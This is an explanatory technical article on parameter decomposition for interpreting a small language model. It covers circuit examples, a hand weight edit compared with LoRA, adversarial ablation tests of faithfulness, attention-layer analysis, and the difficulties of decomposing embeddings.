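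Little in this account of the circuit depends on the comma, so the model should also close the bracket after `u`. They tested this, and `>` was the model's top prediction, with a probability of 0.119. The test was useful because the prediction could have failed.

Both cases rest on short prompts that the researchers chose and interpreted by hand, and they call their accounts incomplete. An attribution graph shows which subcomponents influence which others on one prompt. It doesn't give the functions that turn one reading into the next, so nobody could compute the model's output from it. Removing a subcomponent from the original model gives stronger evidence than an attribution, but the researchers report such tests for only a few of the subcomponents in each graph.

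### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent does only one job, changing its weights should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, `:o`, instead of `:)` or `;)`. Making `o` likely after every colon would have been too broad, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one of the six. Its read direction, v, already detected the right context, so they left it alone and replaced only the direction it writes to, u:

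```
W_new  =  W − (u + α × û) vᵀ
```

Here û is the unit vector in the direction that the unembedding matrix uses to score the token `o`, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula removes the old subcomponent and adds one that writes along −û. The sign is negative because this subcomponent reads a negative number on emoticons. If it reads −4 and α is 3, it writes 12 along û, which raises the score of `o`.

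The edit raised the probability of `o` as intended, but it also changed predictions elsewhere. The researchers measured these side effects with the KL divergence between the original and edited models, both for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and for text in general. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change to the same matrix while disturbing the surrounding tokens as little as possible.

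With 947 training examples, LoRA beat the manual edit on both measures of side effects. With ten examples, LoRA still did better near the emoticons but did worse on text in general. The manual edit itself needed no training examples, but it depended on the decomposition, which took more compute than training the model.

The test also favored the manual edit in some ways. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them. They measured success only on tokens where the edited subcomponent was active, so any emoticon it missed would not have counted against the edit. They also used this subcomponent to find the training examples for LoRA.

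That last choice suggests that a decomposition could also be used to find training examples for an ordinary method when nobody has labeled any. The researchers see promise in manual edits where labeled data is hard to obtain or people need to understand the change. They expect better results from an edit that accounts for layer 3, which still processes the new signal before it reaches the output. They also propose training a LoRA adapter that can read only from, or write only to, the directions of chosen subcomponents.

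## Ablation tests of whether the pieces match the model's own computation

A decomposition can reproduce a model's output and still describe the wrong computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one ran. Likewise, a transcoder might match a layer's output using a different method from the layer's own.

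*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit to show that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation in which each step builds on the last with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs match, but the two circuits can respond differently to an intervention. For example, erasing an intermediate result would break the original circuit but not a shortcut that bypasses that result.

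Parameter decomposition is more constrained, because its pieces run inside the original architecture and add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues use an invented decomposition to show that these constraints don't guarantee a match with the model's own computation. For every training text, the decomposition has a piece that gives the right output on that text by itself and is counted as important only there. One last piece, never counted as important, brings the total to the original weights. This decomposition satisfies parameter faithfulness and needs only one piece per text, but it is a lookup table and would fail on any new text.

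The test exposes the trick if it can remove any combination of unneeded pieces. On text A, the piece for text B counts as unneeded, so a mask may leave it in. Leaving it in adds unrelated weights to the model and ruins the output.

Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a subtler mismatch they call system drift. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. If a decomposition rotates both to (0, 1), their dot product is still 1 and the attention pattern doesn't change. But the dot product of the rotated query and the original key is 0, so ablations that mix original and new weights should prevent drift. The directions that query and key subcomponents write to still varied more between runs than other directions did, which Vigouroux and Sharkey interpret as a sign that some drift remains.

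Another check compares activations inside the masked and original models. Under random masks, the mean squared difference was 0.41 for VPD, and training a decomposition to reduce this difference directly lowered it only to 0.33. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want a perfect match, because some of the activations are interference that the model doesn't use. That makes this check hard to interpret, and they rely mainly on ablations.

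### A longer search for damaging masks

The strictest published test of the VPD decomposition is a longer adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on 128 sequences, using the same sources for all of them, and varied the number of steps:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model | Typical fall in the probability of tokens the original expects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
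| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 times |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 times |
| 160 | 25.3 | 93 billion times |
| 320 | 40.2 | 3 × 10^17 times |

The last column is e raised to the KL divergence. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of about 8, if the original model's predictions are as uncertain as its loss suggests. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than this uniform model because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

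The damage is moderate after 20 steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that text generated with these masks was not entirely nonsensical. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160 or more.

Vigouroux and Sharkey report a lower adversarial KL divergence, 0.45, for a decomposition of the same model that targets only CSS, the code that styles web pages. CSS is much less varied than the Pile, so this result doesn't show that a decomposition of the whole model could do as well.

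### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't require it against every possible mask, because a search tuned to one text can exploit interference. They accept that the interfering pieces contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. But that description is much shorter, and they expect it to fail only under extremely rare combinations of mask and text.

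This is a good reason to tolerate a mask that ruins a single text. It is a weaker defense of the results after 160 steps, because that search had to use the same sources for all 128 sequences. In the earlier example of 1,000 unneeded pieces that each contribute +0.01 or −0.01, a mask tuned to one text can shift the output by about 5. If the signs vary at random between texts, a mask that pushes 128 texts in the same direction shifts each by only about 0.35, close to the ordinary noise of 0.3. With 10,000 pieces, roughly the number of alive subcomponents, such a mask shifts each text by about 3.5 times the ordinary noise, compared with about 50 times for a mask tuned to one text.

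The calculation suggests that some of the damage comes from systematic faults, but it isn't conclusive, because interference in a real model isn't as random as the calculation assumes and later layers can amplify it. A direct test would be to apply a mask found on one batch to fresh text. If the KL divergence fell to around 0.24, its value under random masks during evaluation, the search would have mostly exploited noise. If it stayed high, the decomposition would have a fault that affects text in general.

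If the standard is the ablations people would realistically make, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, the number of search steps matters less than the kind of mask. Two kinds follow from the uses they have in mind:

- Combining explanations adds subcomponents that matter on other texts. The output should be at least about as good as it was without them, which means a loss of 2.94 on average.
- Editing the model removes a fixed set of subcomponents. The damage on unrelated text should be close to zero.

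They suggest concentrating the search on masks built from subcomponents that matter elsewhere in the batch. They also say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations.

Their standard would become stricter if software chose the edits, because a program that searches for the best subcomponents to remove could find a damaging mask that no person would have tried.

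### What random masks miss

To measure the effect of the adversarial term, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without it and kept everything else the same. The version with the adversarial term had a lower loss, especially when the sources were small, meaning that the masks removed most of each unneeded subcomponent. Random masks almost never remove most of every unneeded subcomponent at once, because the average of 10,000 independent sources is nearly always between 0.49 and 0.51, which leaves about half of the unneeded weights in place. Training on random masks alone therefore does little to keep the loss low when all of those weights are removed.

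Random masks also gave a misleading result on the pronoun prompt. Under random masks, the set of six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.969, but it failed the adversarial test after a search of only four steps. A set of 14 subcomponents selected using random masks failed the adversarial test just as badly.

For these single-prompt selections, the researchers let the adversary change only subcomponents that already had some importance on the prompt. This keeps the adversary from exploiting noise in the thousands of other subcomponents. The masks are still tuned to a single text, though, so the test may be too strict.

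On the bracket prompt, removing the layer 1 attention outputs at `v` from the original model lowers the probability of `>` to 0.015. When the researchers removed the corresponding subcomponents from their 158-piece circuit, the probability was 0.021 under the adversarial test but stayed at about 1.000 when only the circuit's remaining subcomponents were switched on. The second, weaker test therefore missed a necessary part of the model. The close match between 0.021 and 0.015 may be partly luck, because an adversarial search tends to lower the probability anyway.

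These results cast doubt on earlier methods that learn a mask over a network's neurons, attention heads or weights and treat the subnetwork it keeps as the circuit for a task. These methods ablate only what the mask removes, so they test a single combination of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues think such subnetworks would very probably fail under adversarial or partial ablation, and so are probably not mechanistically faithful.

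That is a reasonable inference, but the direct evidence for it comes from a few short prompts on one small model. The earlier methods also learn one mask for many texts, which makes it harder to find a combination that works by coincidence. A subnetwork that fails the adversarial test can still produce the behavior when everything else is turned off, but it isn't safe to conclude that the model doesn't use the rest.

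### Whether mechanisms add up

All these tests remove a mechanism by subtracting a fixed piece from the weights. This assumes weight linearity, which means that the mechanisms' weights add up to the network's weights and that subtracting one mechanism leaves the others working. A network could be modular without this property. There might be weights that give the same network without mechanism B, but that can't be obtained by subtracting a fixed piece for B from the original weights.

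For example, suppose a neuron's output is ReLU(a + b − 2), where mechanism A supplies a and mechanism B always supplies b = 2. The neuron then passes on any positive a unchanged. If a is 1 and we subtract B, the output becomes ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so A stops working too. To remove B and keep A, we would also have to change the −2 to 0.

Superposition creates a different difficulty. Take a matrix that multiplies everything by 5, in a network that represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

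```
| 5  0 |
| 0  5 |
```

A natural piece for each feature reads from its direction v and writes 5 times v. Each piece alone gives the right output for its feature, but the three add up to a matrix with 7.5 on the diagonal instead of 5. Scaling them down by a third corrects the sum, but each piece then produces only two thirds of the right output, so computing any feature's output correctly requires all three.

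Parameter decomposition can treat this matrix as a single component of rank 2, so the matrix isn't a counterexample to the method. SPD gave a similar answer for the identity matrix inserted into a toy network. Using one component also avoids an absurdly long description. If the two dimensions held 100 million features, a separate piece for each would take vastly more numbers to describe than the four in the matrix. But the example shows that a decomposition can't always have both one piece per feature and pieces that sum to the weights.

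Some theoretical constructions support weight linearity by fitting more circuits into a network than it has neurons. In these constructions, each circuit has its own weights, the network's weights are the sum of the circuits' weights, and the circuits interfere only a little. It isn't clear that trained networks work this way. The successes on simple superposition networks are weak evidence for weight linearity, because each weight in those networks belongs to only one feature, so the pieces add up automatically.

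If weight linearity fails in a language model, the failure should raise L0 or make ablations damage the output. In the neuron example, VPD would have to count B as needed whenever A is, which raises L0, or else removing B would damage the output. The VPD model's L0 of 205 and its loss of 2.94 with only those subcomponents suggest that weight linearity roughly holds for this model. The extra loss of 0.23 and the damage under adversarial masks could come from places where weight linearity fails, but imperfect training could also cause both.

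### Interactions between subcomponents

The neuron example is a problem only when different mechanisms drive the same neurons at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure how often this happens for pairs of subcomponents c and d in the first matrix of each MLP:

```
I(c, d)  =  ( Σ_i |u_ic| |u_id|  /  Σ_i u_ic² )  ×  ( Σ_t A_c(t) A_d(t)  /  Σ_t A_c(t)² )
```

Here u_ic is the weight with which c writes to neuron i, and A_c(t) is the size of c's reading at token t multiplied by c's causal importance. The first factor measures how much the two subcomponents write to the same neurons, and the second measures how much they are active on the same tokens.

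Suppose c writes to neurons 1 and 2, and d writes to neurons 2 and 3, all with weight 1. The first factor is 1/2. If c is active on four tokens and d on only one of them, each with A equal to 1, the second factor is 1/4. The interaction is the product, 1/8, while c's interaction with itself is 1. The measure isn't symmetric, because a strong subcomponent can change how a neuron responds to a weak one without being much affected in return.

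In layer 0, most interactions were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that the researchers' grouping algorithm had put in the same component, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. Layer 1 had particularly many interactions and by far the fewest alive subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that its decomposition may be "somewhat pathological".

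They expected mostly weak interactions because training should discourage interference between unrelated circuits. For example, a circuit for recalling the Eiffel Tower's city would give wrong answers if a circuit for adding months kept disturbing its neurons. They also speculate that the decomposition itself favors weak interactions, because subcomponents that interact strongly are hard to remove independently. The low values may therefore partly reflect how VPD chose the pieces.

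The measure also doesn't show whether an interaction changes the model's output, and it omits attention, where subcomponents combine nonlinearly too. Because it multiplies each reading by the subcomponent's causal importance, a subcomponent marked as unneeded counts as having no interactions even if it pushes a neuron past its threshold. The measure is therefore a poor check on the neuron example, since it would miss B's interactions if VPD had wrongly given B a causal importance of 0.

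### Redundant mechanisms

Even a decomposition that passed every adversarial test could be incomplete. Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the right token, and only one other token is plausible. The right token has a probability of 0.999999998 with both active and 0.99995 with only one, a KL divergence of only about 0.00005. The importance penalty then favors marking one of the mechanisms as unneeded.

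A longer adversarial search wouldn't reveal the missing duplicate. The search can remove the duplicate but never the mechanism that the decomposition kept, so the output stays correct under every permitted mask. This matters when someone tries to erase a fact from the model, because deleting the kept mechanism would leave the duplicate in place and the model would still produce the fact.

Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that no current parameter decomposition method addresses this. They consider it a particular risk for their targeted method because the duplicate ends up in the remainder, which nobody examines.

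One proposed test removes a subcomponent both from the full model and from a reduced model that contains only the active subcomponents. If a duplicate exists among the inactive subcomponents or in the remainder, it compensates for the removal in the full model but not in the reduced one. The test flags a subcomponent when removing it raises the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and more than 0.2 in the reduced model.

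To check that the test works, the researchers built a toy transformer with deliberate redundancy. The model receives one of 15 symbols followed by an equals sign and has to repeat the symbol. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to do the whole task alone. The final matrix, which comes after both layers, has no duplicate. The test flagged many attention subcomponents, which shows that the decomposition had missed mechanisms deliberately built into the model.

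They then tried the test on two decompositions of language models. For the CSS decomposition, they found preliminary evidence that some redundant mechanisms were hidden in the remainder. The other decomposition, of a 12-layer model on two lines of Python code ("import numpy as" and "import pandas as"), seemed to include all the relevant mechanisms.

The second result offers limited reassurance, because the test works only if removing the subcomponent does almost no harm to the full model, and only a small fraction of subcomponents meet that condition. In the Python decomposition, removing a subcomponent often harmed the full model more than the reduced one, which makes the two effects hard to compare. The test would also miss a duplicate that only partly compensates for the removal.

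## Attention layers and embeddings

Sixteen of the 24 matrices in the VPD decomposition belong to attention layers, which are harder to take apart than MLPs. An attention score depends on a pair of tokens, so a weight in the query matrix has no effect until the query it helps produce is combined with a key from some position in the text. Several heads can also share one behavior, and studying heads one at a time, as most earlier research did, works badly in those cases. The VPD team, whose core members work at the AI company Goodfire, writes in the company's *Paper Summary* that attention is one of the most persistent bottlenecks in interpretability and that no earlier method could automatically find computations that span several heads.

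VPD decomposes attention matrices the same way as other weight matrices. The model has six heads per layer, each with 128-dimensional queries and keys, and a single 768 × 768 matrix holds the query weights for all six. A rank-one piece of that matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and can write to all six heads, because VPD does not restrict a piece to one head.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

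Consider one head, with a query at position t and a key at an earlier position s. The activations entering the layer at these positions are x_t and x_s. A query subcomponent c reads from the direction v_c and writes to u_c, where u_c stands for only the 128 numbers that go to this head. A key subcomponent d does the same with v_d and u_d. The score is the dot product of the query and the key:

```
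query(t)     =  Σ_c (v_c · x_t) u_c
key(s)       =  Σ_d (v_d · x_s) u_d

score(t, s)  =  query(t) · key(s)
             =  Σ_c Σ_d  (v_c · x_t) × (u_c · u_d) × (v_d · x_s)
```

The score is therefore a sum with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. Each term is the product of three numbers: the value the query subcomponent reads, the dot product of the two write directions, and the value the key subcomponent reads. Suppose a query subcomponent reads 2 at "is", a key subcomponent reads 3 at "it", and their write directions have a dot product of 0.5. This pair adds 3 to the score. If another key subcomponent reads 1 at "it", and its write direction has a dot product of −1 with the same query subcomponent's write direction, that pair subtracts 2, and the two pairs together contribute 1.

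The two readings are the same in all six heads, and only the match between the write directions varies between heads. One pair can therefore raise attention in several heads by different amounts, which is how a behavior can span heads.

Cao and colleagues also treat queries and keys as a special case. They measure most interactions by how well the direction one piece writes to matches the direction a later piece reads from. Neither a query piece nor a key piece comes after the other, so their interaction needs a separate calculation in each head.

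### Adding position

The formula so far ignores word order. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. When the model takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations matters. The match between two write directions then depends on the offset τ = t − s, the number of tokens between the two positions:

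```
score(t, s)  =  Σ_c Σ_d  (v_c · x_t) × (u_c · R_τ u_d) × (v_d · x_s)
```

R_τ is the rotation for that offset. In two dimensions, suppose both write directions are (1, 0) and the rotation is 30 degrees per token. The match is 1 at offset 0, 0.87 at offset 1, 0.5 at offset 2, 0 at offset 3 and −0.5 at offset 4. This pair favors recent tokens and disfavors those slightly further back. With a single rotation speed, the pattern would repeat every 12 tokens. RoPE rotates different parts of the query and key at different speeds, so a pair can favor nearby tokens without also favoring distant ones at regular intervals.

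Bushnaq and colleagues derive two measurements from this formula. One, the static interaction strength, comes almost entirely from the weights. It is the match at each offset, multiplied by the lengths of the two read directions. The weights alone don't determine whether a pair usually raises or lowers the score, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a subcomponent unchanged. They therefore use data to find the sign of each subcomponent's average reading on the tokens where it is important. They also rescale the results within each head, since each head turns its scores into attention separately.

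The other measurement is the whole term, including the actual readings on a given text. Because the terms add up to the score, a researcher can remove one pair's term from the sum and see what the attention would be without it.

### What VPD found in layer 1

Bushnaq and colleagues studied attention mainly in layer 1, the second of the four layers:

| Matrix in layer 1 | Subcomponents available | Alive |
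|---|---|---|
| Query | 512 | 15 |
| Key | 512 | 48 |
| Value | 1,024 | 226 |
| Output | 1,024 | 97 |

The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents form 720 pairs in each head, few enough to plot them all. This layer calls for some caution, though, because the researchers suspect its decomposition is somewhat pathological. Also, 512 pieces are too few to reproduce a full-rank query or key matrix, so some of the weights may be left in the remainder.

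Many of the subcomponents are active on recognizable kinds of token:

| Subcomponent | Where it is active |
|---|---|
| Query 308 | Linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" |
| Key 218 | "it" |
| Key 485 | Words such as "there" and "it" that often precede "is" |
| Key 119 | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words |
| Key 290 | Line breaks and end-of-text markers only |
| Value 42 | "and", "or", "but" |
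| Value 178 | Words for time and, less often, place, such as "December" and "South" |
| Output 983 | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

Others depend on position instead of meaning. Queries 149 and 497 tend to be active just after the first token of a text, a pattern missing from their automatic labels. Keys 315, 357 and 121 are mostly important on the first few tokens.

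Most query and key subcomponents have nonzero weights in every head, and none belongs to one head alone. Value and output subcomponents are similarly spread out. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the computations themselves span heads, and the training objective is another reason for caution. If six heads each had a query piece reading the same direction, the six pieces would add up to a single rank-one matrix. Whenever the model needed all six, the merged piece would incur one-sixth of the importance penalty. VPD would therefore merge them whether they formed one mechanism or six that happened to be active at the same time.

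### Attending to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, it is head 1 of layer 1, which places about 60% of its attention on that token on average. Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token a good deal.

The researchers traced this behavior to query 316 and key 329, which have the largest weights of all query and key subcomponents in the layer. These two subcomponents are also important most often, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have their largest weights in head 1 but also have substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their static interaction is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones.

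Together, two tests give good evidence that query 316 and key 329 direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. In the first, the researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time, and only the removal of query 316 clearly changed average attention. It greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. This comparison favors query 316, because removing a subcomponent that is seldom important can hardly change an average over all tokens. Removing query 316 also removes its interactions with every key, not only key 329. In the second, more specific test, the researchers deleted just the term for query 316 and key 329 from the attention scores on individual texts. Attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

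To test whether the heads all copy the same information or each copy something different, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces of the residual stream that the heads read from. A head's value and output matrices together can read from at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The comparison used a matrix version of cosine similarity, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14. They then weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary along it and recalculated the random baseline to match.

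The read subspaces of the five heads compared overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and their write subspaces about as much or slightly more. The differences are small, and there is little sign that the heads duplicate each other. The researchers suggest that spreading the behavior over several heads lets the model copy more information than one head could. Together, the five heads could read from up to 640 dimensions.

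Query 316 also works with key 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, which is useful for closing brackets or continuing a list. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 can attend to much more distant ones. In the bracket-closing circuit, query 316 is the only layer 1 query subcomponent at `v`, and keys 329 and 119 are the two key subcomponents at `<`.

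### Detecting "it is"

Query 308 is more selective. It responds strongly to most linking verbs, including the "is" in "she is", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This is because a query can affect attention only if an earlier token supplies a matching key.

Judging by the static interaction strengths, keys 218 and 485 match query 308. Both interactions are strongest in head 3 and also present in head 5. Key 218 responds strongly to any "it" and, together with query 308, forms what Bushnaq and colleagues call an "it + copula verb" detector (a copula is a linking verb). When the model reaches "is" in "it is", this pair makes head 3 attend back to "it". The pair responds both to an "it" that refers to something, as in "it is mine", and to one that doesn't, as in "it is unusual".

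The detector often mistakenly directs attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the interaction stays strong over long distances. The researchers don't know whether layer 1 comes too early in the model for a more accurate detector or whether the model is too small.

Key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Its pair with query 308 detects phrases such as "there is" and "here are". This pair overlaps with the key 218 pair on "it is", but in "make it probable" only the key 218 pair attends to "it". The two keys tend to be important alongside the same four value subcomponents, 744, 180, 946 and 649, while a fifth, 448, accompanies only key 485. These values seem to carry grammatical information and content.

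Key 485 is usually important only when a linking verb follows. The causal importance network can use that verb because it also attends to later tokens.

The evidence for these detectors comes from interaction strengths and from reading example texts. It is weaker than the evidence for previous-token attention, which includes removing a subcomponent and measuring the result. It also doesn't show what later layers do with the information.

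### Subcomponents that are almost always active

Parameter decomposition looks for subcomponents that are rarely needed, but query 316 and key 329 are needed almost all the time. Together they add almost 2 to layer 1's average L0 of 18.9, or about 10%. This share understates their role, because L0 counts every active subcomponent equally, and the vast majority of attention scores in the layer involve at least one of these two.

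Constant activity makes sense for attention based on position. Suppose key 329 read the same value on every token. Without RoPE, its pair with query 316 would add the same amount to all of a given query's scores, which wouldn't change the attention after the softmax. With RoPE, the amount depends on the offset, so the pair can favor recent tokens whatever they are. This is useful at every position, and no choice of pieces would make the computation rare.

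The ablation tests leave a subcomponent almost intact when its causal importance is close to 1, so they can't easily show whether query 316 is one mechanism or several merged together. The frequency penalty favors splitting a subcomponent like this during training, so the fact that it stayed whole is some evidence that it can't easily be split. But because it works with both key 329 and key 119, it could still count as two mechanisms that share a query.

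Other layers contain similar subcomponents. The pronoun circuit uses layer 3 key subcomponent 145, which is important on almost every token, so its path from "princess" relies on general attention to the previous token rather than attention specific to gender. An explanation of a single prompt has to include such subcomponents even though they don't distinguish that prompt from others.

They can also distort ablation results. The layer 3 output subcomponent that seems to set the general size of the activations did this in the bracket circuit, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether a comparable subcomponent explained layer 2's importance. They kept it, removed the circuit's other layer 2 output subcomponents, and ran the adversarial test. The probability of `>` still fell below 0.001, so the removed subcomponents matter too.

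### Why removing a score doesn't remove attention

Christensen and Smith also point out that a head can still copy information when none of its query or key subcomponents are active. Every score is then 0, so the softmax gives every available position the same weight, such as 10% each for ten positions. The head takes a plain average over those positions, as long as value and output subcomponents are active. Christensen and Smith attach this caveat to their count of active subcomponents in GPT-2, and for the same reason they don't compare their decomposition's size with the results of pruning methods, which delete parts of a network.

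Partial removal can even increase attention. Suppose a head gives four positions scores of 2, −3, −3 and −3:

| Scores | Attention to the four positions |
|---|---|
| 2, −3, −3, −3 | 98.0%, 0.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% |
| 2, 0, −3, −3 | 87.0%, 11.8%, 0.6%, 0.6% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

In the middle row, a mask removes the key at the second position. That position's score rises from −3 to 0, and it receives about 18 times as much attention as before. The removed subcomponents served a function by keeping attention away from that position.

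Setting an attention head's query or key weights to zero makes its scores equal. This is a choice of baseline, like replacing an activation with zero or with its average, though Bushnaq and colleagues count not having to choose a baseline as an advantage of working with weights. The choice is reasonable, since a head needs no query or key weights to take a plain average, but it makes L0 a poor guide to how much an attention layer does.

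### Output matrices read a mixture of tokens

A value matrix reads the activations at one position. An output matrix reads what attention has already gathered from many positions. Let an output subcomponent have the read direction r, and let r_h be the part of it that reads from head h. Its reading at position t is a sum over value subcomponents c, earlier positions s and heads h:

```
reading(t)  =  Σ_c Σ_s  [ Σ_h A_h(t, s) × (r_h · u_c,h) ]  ×  (v_c · x_s)
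```

A_h(t, s) is head h's attention from t to s, and u_c,h is the part of the value subcomponent's write direction that goes to head h. The formula leaves out the remainder of the value matrix. If a value subcomponent reads 4 at `<`, one head gives that position half of its attention, and the two directions have a dot product of 1 in that head, the output subcomponent receives 2 from it. The same 2 could also come from other tokens or heads, so a researcher has to trace the value subcomponents and the attention patterns together to find its source.

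In the bracket circuit, the value subcomponents for `<` are important at `<`, while the output subcomponents that pass the information on are important at `v`. The grouping algorithm of Bushnaq and colleagues misses such links because it groups only subcomponents that are important at the same position. It grouped one layer 1 value subcomponent with two in layer 2, all of which respond to opening angle brackets at the bracket itself, but it can't connect them to the output subcomponents at `v`. The same problem arises for an induction head, like the one in the toy transformer, because its query and key may never be important at the same token. The researchers also haven't yet studied how attention subcomponents in different layers combine.

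### The embedding matrix

VPD did not decompose the model's largest matrix, which serves as both embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings). This matrix holds 38.6 million weights, about 58% of the total, so VPD decomposed less than half of the model's weights even though it covered every matrix between the embedding and unembedding. Bushnaq and colleagues state that they omitted the matrix but give no reason in that passage.

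Not decomposing the embedding matrix leaves gaps in the explanations. In the pronoun circuit, for example, the whole embedding of "princess" enters as a single unit, and nothing separates its femaleness from its royalty. The read directions of later subcomponents partly fill these gaps, because taking the dot product of a read direction with all 50,277 rows of the embedding matrix shows which tokens would trigger that subcomponent directly.

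The model also has a path that involves no subcomponents. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the current token's embedding remains part of the unembedding's input. If all 24 decomposed matrices were zero, the model would still make predictions from the similarity between this token's embedding row and every other row. Every masked run keeps this path intact, so no ablation tests it.

### What decomposing the embedding would take

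At the input, the embedding simply looks up one row. It is therefore already a sum of 50,277 rank-one pieces, one per token, and the model needs only one of them at each position. This split meets all four aims of parameter decomposition, but it doesn't show what any two words have in common. Take four tokens with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Token | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| prince | 1 | 1 |
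| princess | 1 | −1 |
| boy | 0 | 1 |
| girl | 0 | −1 |

Two pieces, one for each column, would describe the structure well, but "prince" and "princess" need both. If the tokens are equally common and the model uses all this information, L0 is 1.5, compared with 1 for a lookup table with one piece per token. The importance penalty therefore favors the lookup table, and so does the frequency penalty, because each piece is active less often. One piece per input was the right answer in the toy superposition networks because the inputs were unrelated. Since words are related, the same objective would give an uninformative result here. Allowing fewer pieces than tokens would force some sharing, but the outcome could then depend heavily on the limit.

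The output end has the opposite problem, because the model uses every row at every position. Each token's probability depends on the scores of all the others, and removing a row sets that token's score to 0, which the softmax still counts as an ordinary score, as in attention. Suppose the right token has a score of 10 and the other 50,276 each have −5, which gives the right token a probability of 98.5%. Removing all the other rows raises their scores to 0 and cuts this to 30.5%. A decomposition would need another baseline, such as each token's average score, or it would have to count a large part of the matrix as important at every position.

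Using the same matrix at the input and the output also complicates the decomposition. A rank-one piece of this matrix has one number per token and a direction in the residual stream. At the input, the piece adds its direction to the residual stream, scaled by the current token's number. At the output, it changes each token's score in proportion to that token's number and the residual stream's component along the direction. A piece might be necessary for one use and not for the other. At "lost" in the pronoun prompt, the model uses the row for "lost" at the input but has to score "her" at the output. Each piece would therefore need two causal importances at every position. Treating the input and output as separate matrices would let each have its own pieces, but it would double the number of weights to decompose, to 77 million.

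Memory is another obstacle. If training had to learn both lists in full, using one piece per token would require about 21 times as many numbers as all the pieces in the current decomposition. The causal importance network would need another 103 million weights in its last layer to predict one importance for each of these pieces, or twice as many to predict two.

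## How many subcomponents to use

Researchers set the maximum number of subcomponents for each matrix before training. If this number determined how finely a decomposition divides the model, the pieces would partly reflect the researchers' choice. Transcoders have this problem, because a larger dictionary usually gives narrower features. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD avoids it, and tested this by varying the number of subcomponents available.

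### Slots, alive subcomponents and active subcomponents

Three different numbers describe the size of a decomposition:

| Number | In the main VPD run | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Slots (subcomponents available to training) | 38,912 | The researcher |
| Alive (used at least occasionally) | 9,972 | Training, under the chosen penalties |
| Active at an average token (L0) | 205 | Training, under the chosen penalties |

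The importance penalty mainly controls how many subcomponents are active at once. The frequency penalty also affects how many stay alive, because it favors several rarely used subcomponents over one that is active all the time.

The average alive subcomponent is active on about 2.1% of tokens, or one token in 49. L0 is roughly the number of alive subcomponents multiplied by this average frequency, so it can stay the same while a decomposition becomes much finer. For example, if a transcoder has 4,000 features and always uses 16 per token, each feature is active on one token in 250 on average. With 32,000 features, the average falls to one token in 2,000, but L0 is still 16. A low L0 therefore doesn't show that a method has avoided feature splitting.

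The share of slots in use is 38% in layer 0 and 36% in layer 3, but only 9% in layer 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues advise choosing too many subcomponents over too few. After a trial run, they plot the logarithm of each subcomponent's mean causal importance. The plot usually drops sharply between the subcomponents in use and the rest, which shows how many the matrix needs. They say training works best with somewhat more than that, up to about twice as many.

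Their own main run worked with almost four times as many slots as alive subcomponents. The main drawback of too many slots may be wasted memory and computation, since an unused slot needs as much of both as a used one.

### Why spare slots should stay empty

Suppose part of a model copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged. Two subcomponents can do this, one for each dimension, and most signals need both. With six more subcomponents available, training could instead produce eight that each read from and write to a different direction, with the directions spaced 22.5 degrees apart. A signal along one of these directions would need only the matching subcomponent, so L0 would fall from 2 to 1.

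VPD's masks may leave unneeded pieces on, and these pieces overlap with the signal. With all eight pieces at full strength, the output is four times too large. Random masks leave the seven unneeded pieces at half strength on average, which makes the output 2.5 times too large. A test that switched off those seven would not reveal the problem. Because n evenly spaced pieces at full strength multiply the signal by n/2, splitting the signal 100 ways could make the output 50 times too large.

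A transcoder doesn't have this problem, because its inactive features never contribute to the output. Researchers can keep adding narrower features, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in the extreme case a transcoder could have one for every training example.

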